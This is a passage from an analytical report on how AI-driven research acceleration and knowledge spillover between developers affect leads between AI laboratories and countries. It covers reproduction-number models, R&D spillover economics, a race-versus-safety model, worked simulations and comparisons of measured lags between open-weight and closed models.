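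Here w is how strongly a gain in capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, human review and the training of the next model. The hardening rate σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. A small gain grows from one generation of models to the next if R is above one and fades if R is below one.

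With constant coefficients and no delays, this model reduces to the own-research law with η = χ × w − σ, so R passes one exactly where η passes zero. Adding chips or staff speeds up progress but doesn't change R in the basic version.

An improvement helps with research only after it has gone into a new model that the developer can use. So however fast research becomes, a small gain can't grow faster than ln(R) divided by the time between generations. With R at 1.1 and half a year between generations, the gain takes at least 3.6 years to double, so a developer could cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

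In Burtsev's matrix for several developers, each entry is the effect of one developer's progress on another's research, or on its own research along the diagonal, divided by the receiving developer's hardening rate. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the most self-sustaining mix of gains multiplies itself. This number can be above one even if every diagonal entry is below one, so a group can accelerate together when none of its members would accelerate alone.

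Two equal developers are enough to show how this works. Let k be the internal gain and m the transfer, meaning the gain each developer receives from the other's progress. Suppose that the two have small extra log capabilities u₁ and u₂, that progress normally runs at speed v, and that there is no delay. Then

du₁/dt = v × σ × [(k − 1) × u₁ + m × u₂]

and the same holds for u₂ with the subscripts swapped. Adding the two equations gives the growth of joint progress, and subtracting them gives the growth of the lead:

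d(u₁ + u₂)/dt = v × σ × (k + m − 1) × (u₁ + u₂)

d(u₁ − u₂)/dt = v × σ × (k − m − 1) × (u₁ − u₂)

Joint progress therefore amplifies when k + m is above one, but the lead amplifies only when k − m is above one. Transfer makes it easier for joint progress to amplify and harder for the lead to.

| Internal gain k | Transfer m | k + m | k − m | Joint progress | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | fades | shrinks |
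| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | amplifies | shrinks |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | amplifies | shrinks |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.05 | amplifies | amplifies |

In the third row, either developer would accelerate by itself, and yet a lead between them still closes.

In the second row, k = 0.9 and m = 0.2. If σ is 1 and both developers grow by about 10% a month, an extra gain that both share grows by 1% a month, while a lead shrinks by 3% a month and halves in 23 months. If the developers are level, they follow the own-research law with η = 0.1, compared with η = −0.1 for each without any exchange. Starting from 10% growth a month, they would need about 37 months to improve 100-fold with exchange and about 58 months without it.

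In this model, if the leader cuts off all exchange, its lead decays by 1% a month instead of 3%, but its own progress slows down instead of accelerating. Learning from the follower while giving nothing back does not restore the acceleration. For two developers with the same internal gain k but unequal transfers, the group's reproduction number is k plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If either transfer is zero, joint progress amplifies only if k alone is above one. The follower's discoveries still help the leader, but the leader's discoveries no longer help the follower to make more of them. The earlier models, in which nothing returns to the leader, also have one transfer equal to zero.

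As in the models where copying speeds up along with research, the speed v affects how quickly a lead changes, but not whether it grows or shrinks, unless part of the transfer still runs at human speed. Like a leak, the transfer m counts only what is new to the receiver, so its value in a close race depends on how much the two developers' research differs. Burtsev lists transfer between organisations among the quantities that still need measuring.

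### Closed laboratories and an open ecosystem

Burtsev simulates three arrangements to see how the exchange could affect a whole transition. Capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm, and hardening rises without bound near that limit, so every period of amplification eventually ends. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly broad competence across important tasks, at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The simulation starts in 2026 and, without any feedback from AI to research, would reach AGI in 2050, a date he chose to roughly match expert surveys.

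| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay before a gain returns (years) | Years until the first AGI | Years until the first ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

In the closed arrangement, the leading laboratory starts with an internal gain of exactly one, the other two are below one, and little passes between the three. In the open ecosystem, all three are below one, but strong exchange makes the group self-amplifying. Laboratories in both arrangements reach AGI in about 2036. The closed ones reach ASI in 2042 or 2043, while the open ones reach it in about 2039 with a fifth less research effort.

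These dates aren't forecasts, and Burtsev calls all the strategic parameters illustrative. The open and closed cases differ in effort, delay and internal gain as well as in exchange, so the gap of about four years doesn't measure the effect of openness alone.

The closed laboratories drift apart over time because Burtsev gives them unequal internal gains, although an internal gain of one is too low for a lead to amplify between equal developers. Exchange pulls equal developers together, but a gap remains between unequal ones. For example, if one developer has an internal gain of 1.0 and the other 0.8, with a transfer of 0.1 each way, the group's reproduction number is 1.04. In the mix of gains that grows, the stronger developer's share is 2.4 times the weaker one's.

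### A lead that grows through use

A leader's progress can also depend on how widely its AI is used, because use generates data and experience. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) presents RAND's model of two rival blocs, which includes this feedback. The model tracks the leader's advantage over the follower as log differences in the quality of their AI (the technology gap x), how much of it they put to work (the deployment gap z), and the infrastructure available to run it (the hardware gap h). A fourth variable, the capital gap, matters when investment adjusts slowly.

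Once the leader's initial advantages have run out, and while hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the technology and deployment gaps:

dx/dt = λx × x + b × z

dz/dt = r × x + λz × z

The coefficient b is how much a deployment gap adds to the technology gap through learning, and r is how much better technology widens the deployment gap. When the catch-up term λx is negative, knowledge diffuses to the follower and the technology gap closes in proportion to its size. At −0.14 a year, half the gap closes in about five years. When λx is positive, the technology lead reinforces itself. λx therefore combines two forces that the earlier equations kept separate. For a small lead, it corresponds to η × g − δ, the leader's self-reinforcement minus diffusion. The deployment term λz is always negative in the simulations.

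A temporary lead fades away if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > b × r

and becomes lasting if either condition fails. The first fails when technology feeds on itself strongly enough. The second compares a loop with the forces that drain it. A deployment gap speeds up the leader's learning, the resulting technology gap widens deployment, and each gap meanwhile decays at its own rate. If a trip round the loop returns more than was there at the start, both gaps keep growing. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. With both gaps decaying at 14% a year, b and r need to be only just above 0.14 each for the lead to last, even though technology is diffusing to the follower all the time.

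If faster diffusion doubles the rate at which the technology gap decays, b × r must also double for the flywheel to sustain a lead. Scarce hardware adds another loop, in which the leader's higher income pays for more chips, which allow more deployment and therefore more learning. With every gap decaying at 20% a year and b at 0.9, this loop sustains a lead if each unit of the income gap adds more than about 0.036 a year to the hardware gap.

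Sytsma simulated 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In about a fifth of them the blocs converged, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of these extreme cases, 96% had a positive λx. But these proportions are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma sampled from. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five draws in eight are positive, and any positive draw breaks the second condition because λz is negative.

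The top of that range depends on a guess about spillover. Sytsma starts from estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025) and supposes that automation makes software progress four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of this progress matters for technology quality and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lead after diffusion and imitation. The result is 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the speed-up remained, the result would be 0.21. The calculation also seems to mix two quantities. It gives the speed at which the gap widens, but λx is a coefficient that multiplies the gap, and the two are equal only when the log gap is one.

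The fastest diffusion in RAND's simulations halves the technology gap in 2.3 years, compared with 6.5 months for the capability gap in Gan's leader-follower calibration. RAND's variable covers the technology of a whole economy, which probably spreads more slowly than research ideas do between AI laboratories. The fourfold difference still matters in a model where diffusion is the main brake.

The equations describe only gaps, so they don't show whether a gap is widening because the leader is speeding up or because the follower is slowing down. The model also holds λx constant. Sytsma notes that if catch-up strengthened as the gap grew, the gap would converge to a very large but finite size instead of growing without limit. If the follower absorbed less as the gap grew, the effect would be the opposite.

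### How leaks change the incentive to do research

All of these models take the developers' research effort as given, but a company may fund a different amount of research if a rival will get part of the results for free.

The standard analysis is *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two identical firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. A firm's research lowers its own production cost, and lowers its rival's by a fraction β of that amount. β is the leak share from the earlier equation, applied here in both directions. Each extra unit of research costs more than the one before.

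In the second stage, a firm's output depends on

(2 − β) × own research + (2β − 1) × rival's research

The sign of the second term changes at β = 0.5. If less than half of a rival's research leaks, the rival's cost advantage takes customers away, and the firm loses more from this than it gains from the leak. If more than half leaks, the rival's research helps the firm.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin then compare firms that choose their research separately with firms that choose it together, to maximise their joint profit, and still compete for customers afterwards. The solutions are

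research when choosing separately = D × (2 − β) / [C − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

research when choosing together = D × (1 + β) / [C − (1 + β)²]

where D is the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the initial unit cost, and C is larger when research is more expensive. The two are equal at β = 0.5. Below that, firms that choose together do less research, because each takes into account the harm it would do to the other. Above it they do more, because each takes into account the benefit.

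The table shows an example with C = 9. Figures are scaled so that the research of separate firms without leaks equals 100. The last column is a firm's own savings plus those it receives from its rival.

| Leak share β | Research per firm, choosing separately | Research per firm, choosing together | Total cost saving per firm, choosing separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 90 | 59 | 112 |
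| 0.5 | 78 | 78 | 117 |
| 0.75 | 64 | 103 | 112 |
| 1 | 50 | 140 | 100 |

Leaks always reduce the research that separate firms do. As the leakage rate β rises from zero to one half, each firm's total progress still increases, because what it receives outweighs the cut in its own research. Above one half, total progress falls. With full leakage, each firm does half as much research as it would with no leaks and makes the same total progress. The peak at one half and the equal progress at zero and full leakage hold for any value of C that the model allows, because total progress depends on β only through (2 − β)(1 + β).

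A growth model that adds spillover and keeps the leader's effort unchanged would therefore overstate progress, at least if AI companies behaved like these firms. They might not, because in the model the firms are equal, research happens once, and no firm has a lead to lose. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin say that their model ignores many crucial aspects of research. It also leaves out Cohen and Levinthal's point that firms may do more research where knowledge spills over, because they need their own research to understand what they receive.

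The leak share can also vary. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1990), a correction to the earlier article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect generic research to leak more than specific applied development, and more spillover where products are standardised. They also expect members of a research agreement to share more than competitors do, up to the limit of β = 1 for integrated laboratories. An agreement between two AI developers would then change both who decides on research and how much of it leaks. The correction reverses a ranking for small leaks, where firms that compete throughout do more research than firms that cooperate at either or both stages, but it keeps the divide at one half.

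### When every laboratory publishes at once

An AI company may also hold back because its research could cause a disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power goes into capability research. A laboratory that reaches the end of the takeoff earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. But faster progress also raises the risk of losing control of AI, because safety researchers have less time to learn before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future value of all three.

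Each laboratory considers the damage to its own prospects but not to the others', and it wants to beat them to the prize. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule set one research share for all three to maximise their joint value, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough. In Gan's calibration, the racing laboratories put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. Under the common rule they put in 0.06% and take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

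Gan then supposes that every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. All three now work from one shared frontier and arrive on the same date, so no laboratory can improve its chance of the prize by doing more research. Extra research by one laboratory used to bring its own arrival forward in full, but now it moves the common date by only a third as much, while adding as much danger as before. Each laboratory therefore makes the same comparison between speed and danger as under the common rule, and average research falls to the same 0.06% without any agreement on speed.

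This result is the reverse of Burtsev's, in which the open ecosystem moves from AGI to ASI fastest. Burtsev sets research effort in advance, so more sharing can only make that effort more productive. In Gan's model, laboratories adjust their effort, but sharing doesn't make research more productive, so three laboratories that pool their findings at a 50% research share advance no faster than one working alone at 50%.

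The effect this leaves out can be estimated by assuming that the three laboratories' research adds up perfectly, as if one laboratory had three times the compute. Research speed, which scales with the square root of compute, would rise by a factor of 1.7. The takeoff would take about 12.5 months instead of 18 at the 50% share, and about 60 instead of 69 at the 0.06% share. Laboratories would choose somewhat different shares in that case, but the gain from pooling looks small compared with the slowdown from the cut in effort. Perfect addition also overstates the gain, since competing laboratories duplicate some of each other's work.

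The size of that cut depends on the assumed danger. Like the 18 months, the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan fits the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose the 50% share, so the 18-month race is an input to the model, not a finding. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule allows 0.72% of compute for capability research, and the same arrival formula gives about 48 months. If safety research produced no new knowledge over time, delay would only add exposure, and laboratories would not slow down, either when racing or under a common rule. The model also assumes that laboratories agree on the danger. A laboratory that thought it negligible would have no reason to slow down, whether or not everyone published.

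Gan treats immediate and complete publication as an ideal that real releases fall short of for several reasons. Late publication leaves the publishing laboratory with a head start. In the fitted contest model, a three-month lead over two equally advanced rivals would raise a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 39%, and a twelve-month lead would raise it to 55%. Laboratories could also keep some research private, which would bring back a reason to race.

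Foreign rivals are the most serious omission for a leader worried about a follower abroad. Published findings would reach them too, and Gan notes that limiting publication to domestic laboratories would require some restriction on foreign access. A foreign developer that read the published findings without publishing its own could build on the shared frontier and still gain from getting ahead of it.

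## One six-month lead under each assumption

The results of the models above are hard to compare because the models describe different followers, so this section starts every spillover assumption from the same pair of developers. The leader follows the own-research law with g0 = 0.10 and η = 0.5, as before. The follower is six months behind, so the leader is 1.69 times as capable. The follower's capability grows 7.7% a month, which was the leader's rate six months earlier. Spillover supplies 80% of that growth, close to the share that Gan calculated. The follower's own research supplies the other 1.5 percentage points, so at equal capability the follower would do research at a fifth of the leader's speed.

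This follower is much weaker than the equal developers in most of the earlier examples. With no spillover, it would fall behind quickly.

The starting growth determines the one coefficient in each catch-up formula. In the log-gap formula, the diffusion rate is 11.7% a month. If the leader halted at the start, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, which matches the AI Futures Project's judgment about China.

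The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, and the calendar lag at month 18. The figures were calculated for this report from the equations and are not published estimates or forecasts. "Constant rate" means the catch-up coefficient never changes. "Rising rate" means it grows in proportion to the leader's research speed, which is ten times its starting value by month 18.

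| Spillover assumption | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | As month 20 approaches | Calendar lag at month 18 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 3.1 | 8.7 | 125 | no limit | 20.4 |
| Fixed six-month lag | 2.0 | 3.1 | 16 | no limit | 6.0 |
| Constant rate, level gap | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.9 | no limit | 3.3 |
| Constant rate, log gap | 2.0 | 2.9 | 12 | no limit | 5.0 |
| Constant rate, saturating | 2.1 | 3.2 | 20 | no limit | 6.9 |
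| Rising rate, level gap | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Rising rate, log gap | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Rising rate, saturating | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

For the first six months, all the versions with spillover give nearly the same lead. By month 18 they range from 2 to 20.

### Why the results differ

Under a fixed lag, the follower repeats the leader's growth six months late. At month 18 the follower grows 25% a month, as the leader did at month 12, but the leader grows 100% a month. Spillover still supplies exactly 80% of the follower's growth, so the amount it supplies has more than tripled since the start. That is too little to keep up with the leader, whose growth has risen tenfold.

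With a constant rate, spillover increases only when the gap does. In the log-gap version, the follower at month 18 gets 29 points of monthly growth from spillover and 6 from its own research, about a third of what it needs to keep up. Spillover adds 53 points under the level-gap formula and 14 under the saturating formula, just below its cap of 15. The choice of formula changes the size of the lead, but in all three versions the leader grows too fast for the follower to keep up at a constant spillover rate.

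When the spillover rate rises with the leader's research, a given gap always supplies the follower with the same share of the leader's growth. The lead then widens only until spillover and the follower's own research together match the leader's growth. With the log gap, this happens at a ratio of 2.1, where spillover supplies 86% of the growth the follower needs and its own research supplies 14%.

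The rising rate is a strong assumption. In the log-gap version, a discovery takes 8.5 months on average to reach the follower at the start and only 26 days at month 18. This could happen if the follower uses the leader's newest model as its researcher, as Whitfill's fast follower does. But Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovations would have to train a new model, which might take three months. If the average delay cannot fall below three months, the limit takes effect at about month 13, when the leader is twice as capable as the follower. By month 18 the leader is 4.0 times as capable, and the ratio is still rising.

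### Halving the spillover

Better security, or restrictions on who can use the leader's models, might reduce spillover. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and spillover wouldn't necessarily fall in proportion to the data. Halving spillover is a simple way to test how much the result depends on it.

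Halving the coefficient halves spillover at any given gap but doesn't change the follower's own research. With a rising rate, the lead then levels off at 3.0 for the level gap and 4.7 for the log gap. In these versions, the follower falls further behind until the wider gap restores most of the lost spillover.

With saturating catch-up, the lead never levels off once spillover is halved. At full strength, spillover could supply a very distant follower with up to 151% of the leader's growth, so the cap didn't matter. Halving it lowers the cap to 75%, and the follower's own research adds at most 15%, so the follower can't match the leader's growth at any distance. The ratio reaches 8.4 at month 18, which is still lower than under the fixed lag, but it keeps rising. A cut of about a third is enough to cause this, because it lowers the cap to the leader's own growth rate.

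Epoch AI gives reasons to expect a limit on how much of a gap a follower can close by copying. It guesses that distillation could narrow the disadvantage of companies with about a tenth of the frontier developers' compute several-fold, but not remove it. For instance, when DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Distillation also can't fully replace the large-scale trial-and-error training that reasoning models need. The cap in the equation instead limits the speed of copying, which none of Epoch's examples measures.

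### Whose research speed sets the pace

So far, the copying rate has risen with the leader's research speed. This favors the follower, because its own AI does the copying. If copying speeds up only as fast as the follower's own research, as in the absorptive-capacity model, falling behind also slows the follower's copying. The table compares where the lead settles under each assumption, from the same starting point.

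| Catch-up speeds up with | Spillover | Level gap | Log gap | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's research | Full | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| The leader's research | Half | 3.0 | 4.7 | no limit |
| The follower's research | Full | 2.1 | 2.4 | no limit |
| The follower's research | Half | 4.2 | no limit | no limit |

If the follower's research sets the pace, saturating catch-up fails even at full strength, but slowly. The ratio is only 3.3 at month 18, when the leader is 100 times as capable as at the start, so an observer could easily mistake this for a stable lead.

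With full spillover, the log gap still settles at 2.4, but only if the follower stays close enough. Above a leader-to-follower ratio of about 28, the follower's research is too slow to use what it could learn, and the gap widens permanently. With half the spillover, the ratio is about 10 at month 18 and passes 28 in the last three weeks before month 20. Restoring full spillover would bring the log gap back towards 2.4 only if it happened before the ratio passed 28. This agrees with Sytsma's simulations of rival blocs, in which the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is still small.

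### Ranking the assumptions

One way to rank the assumptions is to change them one at a time and compare the lead at month 18. The baseline is the log gap with full spillover and a rate that rises with the leader's research. The last column repeats the calculation with η = 0.05, near Forethought's median estimate, and with the coefficients reset so that spillover again supplies 80% of the follower's starting growth.

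| Change from the baseline | Ratio at month 18, η = 0.5 | Ratio at month 18, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Level gap | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Saturating catch-up | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Copying speeds up with the follower's research | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Spillover supplies 50% of starting growth, own research more | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Average delay can't fall below three months | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Half the spillover | 4.3 | 2.8 |
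| Constant rate | 12 | 1.9 |
| No spillover | 125 | 8.4 |

With η = 0.5, the most important assumption, apart from removing spillover altogether, is whether catch-up speeds up with research. If it does, the lead settles near twofold. Otherwise the lead grows without limit, which also happens later on if catch-up includes a slow step that never speeds up. The amount of spillover matters next most. In some versions it changes only the size of the lead, but it can also turn a stable lead into a growing one if catch-up has a cap or runs at the follower's pace. A cap makes little difference in the table because full spillover keeps the follower far from it, but it becomes decisive when spillover falls by about a third.

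The choice between the level gap and the log gap matters much less. It reverses the result only where the follower's research determines the pace of progress and spillover is weak.

The results are not very sensitive to the starting share of spillover. ChinaTalk cites a lower estimate of dependence on the leader than the 80% used here. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that the leading American laboratories' roughly sixteenfold compute advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months over China, and that distillation recovers about half of it. This is a share of the lead, not of monthly progress, so it doesn't convert directly into the share used here. If spillover supplied 50% of the follower's starting growth and its own research the rest, the constant-rate lead at month 18 would be 13-fold instead of 12-fold. With a rising rate, the lead would settle at 2.2 for the level gap,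 2.6 for the log gap and 7.7 for saturating catch-up. These leads are larger than with the 80% share because the follower's own research depends on its weaker AI, while spillover in these versions keeps up with the leader.

With η = 0.05, the amount of spillover becomes the most important assumption, because a follower with a fifth of the leader's research speed needs help however slowly progress accelerates. Whether copying speeds up hardly matters, since the leader's growth rises only from 10% to 11% a month over the eighteen months. A fixed lag also gives a ratio of 1.9. If the median estimate is right, measuring how much spillover there is would be more useful than arguing about the form of the spillover equation, unless speed jumps sharply when automation arrives.

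### When research does not accelerate

At η = 0, the leader grows a steady 10% a month, the six-month lead corresponds to a ratio of 1.82, and every version with full spillover keeps the ratio there. Research speed is constant, so the versions with a constant rate and those with a rate that rises with research speed are identical. Halving the spillover raises the ratio at which the lead settles to 2.6 for the level gap, 3.3 for the log gap and 10 for saturating catch-up. The ratio settles even in the saturating version at η = 0 because the follower's own research doesn't fall further behind the leader's as the gap widens.

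When η is below zero, research slows as capability rises, and tying catch-up to research speed, which helps the follower during an acceleration, now holds it back. With η = −0.5, the same six-month lag starts at a ratio of 2.04. Under a fixed lag or a constant log-gap rate, the ratio falls to about 1.4 by month 18 and keeps falling towards 1. If the catch-up rate follows the leader's research speed, catch-up slows too, and the ratio settles between 1.5 and 1.7.

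A positive η also might not last. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards a vertical asymptote, which η = 0.5 implies, is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest. It describes growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. If the leader's growth rate kept rising in this way, the constant-rate leads would still increase without limit, but more gradually.

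If research instead stopped accelerating at month 18 and both developers eventually settled at ten times their original research speed, the leads under the fixed-lag and log-gap assumptions would all level off. The ratio would end at about 400 with a fixed lag, about 900 with a constant log-gap rate and about 2 with a rising one. The constant rate would leave the follower further behind than the fixed lag, although it left the follower closer at month 18. With the constant rate, the follower's calendar lag shrank while the leader was accelerating, but it would grow again to almost seven months once the leader's speed was steady.

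### Months or multiples

On any given date, a larger capability ratio also means a longer calendar lag, so the assumptions rank in the same order by either measure. Over time, however, the two measures can move in opposite directions. With the constant log-gap rate, the leader goes from 1.69 to 12 times as capable while its lead shrinks from six months to five.

Measuring the lead by catch-up time gives a third answer. If the leader halted at month 18 in that version, the follower would need about 10 months to catch up, down from 12 at the start, so a twelvefold lead would give the leader no extra time for a pause. With the rising rate, the leader loses almost all of its time to respond even though the capability ratio barely changes. The catch-up time falls to about a month and a half, assuming that copying keeps its month-18 speed after the halt.

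A follower that overtakes the leader may still not finish the takeoff first. In one of Gan's cases, both countries agree to a 36-month pause, and the follower secretly breaks it from the first day. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but then has nothing left to learn from it and progresses slowly on its own research. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. Overtaking therefore helps the follower only if it can use its temporary advantage before then.

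The capability gap for a given lead in months likewise depends on when the lead is measured. Anthropic estimates that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Under the running example's growth law, that lead would make the leader 2.6 to 4.8 times as capable as the follower at the start and 49 to 169 times as capable at month 18.

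## What measured lags say about spillover

In the worked example, every version with spillover gives nearly the same lead for the first six months, so telling the versions apart with real data takes a long record or an unusual event. The most detailed public record compares open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and most of the strongest closed ones from American companies, so it also roughly measures China's lag.

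### Several lags for one model

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Several groups estimated its lag in roughly the same way, by finding an earlier closed model that did about as well and counting the months between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its estimate in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covered only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis computes from many benchmarks.

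| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Lag at release (months) | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less | Z.ai |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | AISI |
| Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | CAISI |
| Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
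| Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 | AISI |

The measured lag is shortest by the developer's own claim and longest on the longest tasks. In AISI's main long test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, connects this with the idea that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI is more cautious, since it has only a few such tests and can't tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

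Epoch AI uses a more formal method for its four-month average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag would be six months under a stricter test that required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one.

A tiny difference in score can change the strict lag by months. In April 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored 150.00. Under the strict rule GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5, so its lag was eight months. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, its lag would have been shorter, because it would have started at the release of the next closed model to set a record. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 is almost ten points wide.

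### Release dates and tuned benchmarks

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, tracks lags on a fixed, old version of the Artificial Analysis index, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). By his figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when it came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so a follower that releases a model every six months has an average lag three months longer than its lag on release days. Raschka's figures of roughly two to six months are for release days, whereas Epoch AI averages over every day.

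The delay before a leader releases a model also hides part of its lead. The correction is

true lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If the leader holds a model back for three months before release and the follower for one, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of six. Epoch AI names unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low.

It also suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for public benchmarks. CAISI's results are consistent with this. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%. Harder tests separate models more even without tuning, so the whole difference can't be attributed to tuning. *How far behind are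 open models*, which compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks, estimates that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that measured gaps may be too large, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may serve them in a degraded form.

### Whether the lag is changing

Epoch AI's earlier edition put the average lag at three months and about 7 index points for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI concluded that the gap was widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant.

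Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reported in September 2026 that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. It fitted trends to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's growth rates, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

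At those rates, the lag shrinks by 0.4 months every month, so it would have been about nine months a year earlier and would reach zero in about eleven months. Nine months fits AISI's hacking results for 2025 but not Epoch AI's broader average of three months. Extrapolating to zero is also doubtful, since a follower that relies on spillover slows down as it catches up. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

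The hacking results may already have reversed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its mid-year figures whether open-weight models would match them. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models, although it outperformed GLM-5.2, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking in October and about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly in September. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, which may partly explain the longer hacking lag.

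### Why a steady lag fits every form

Suppose these difficulties disappeared and the lag turned out to be exactly L months, year after year, behind a leader that grows at a steady rate. Equal developers who share nothing would produce that record, and so would a pure copier with a fixed delay. Proportional catch-up would produce it too, at any diffusion rate that satisfies

δ = s / L

where s is the share of the follower's growth that spillover supplies. The leader's growth rate cancels out. The lag therefore sets a ceiling on the diffusion rate, 1/L, which a follower reaches if it does no research of its own. For a lag of four months the ceiling is 25% a month. Below the ceiling, any rate is possible.

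| Spillover's share of the follower's growth | Diffusion rate for a four-month lag | Time to catch a halted leader (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 12.5% a month | 5.5 |
| 80% | 20% a month | 8.0 |
| 100% | 25% a month | never quite |

For an eight-month lag, the rates halve and the catch-up times double.

The missing share matters when people use the lag to decide how long a leader could slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China before Chinese projects pull ahead. That limit is the time Chinese projects would need to catch up, which could be four months, eight months or more if the measured lag is four months.

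The AI Futures Project thinks leaks explain why the big AI companies are all within about a year of each other. Similar budgets, similar staff and a common starting point in published research could also keep them close, so small lags among the large American companies are by themselves weak evidence of spillover.

### What unequal compute adds

A short lag is stronger evidence of spillover when the follower has far fewer chips, because without spillover its lag should keep growing. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and the two models' scores are within two points of each other. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

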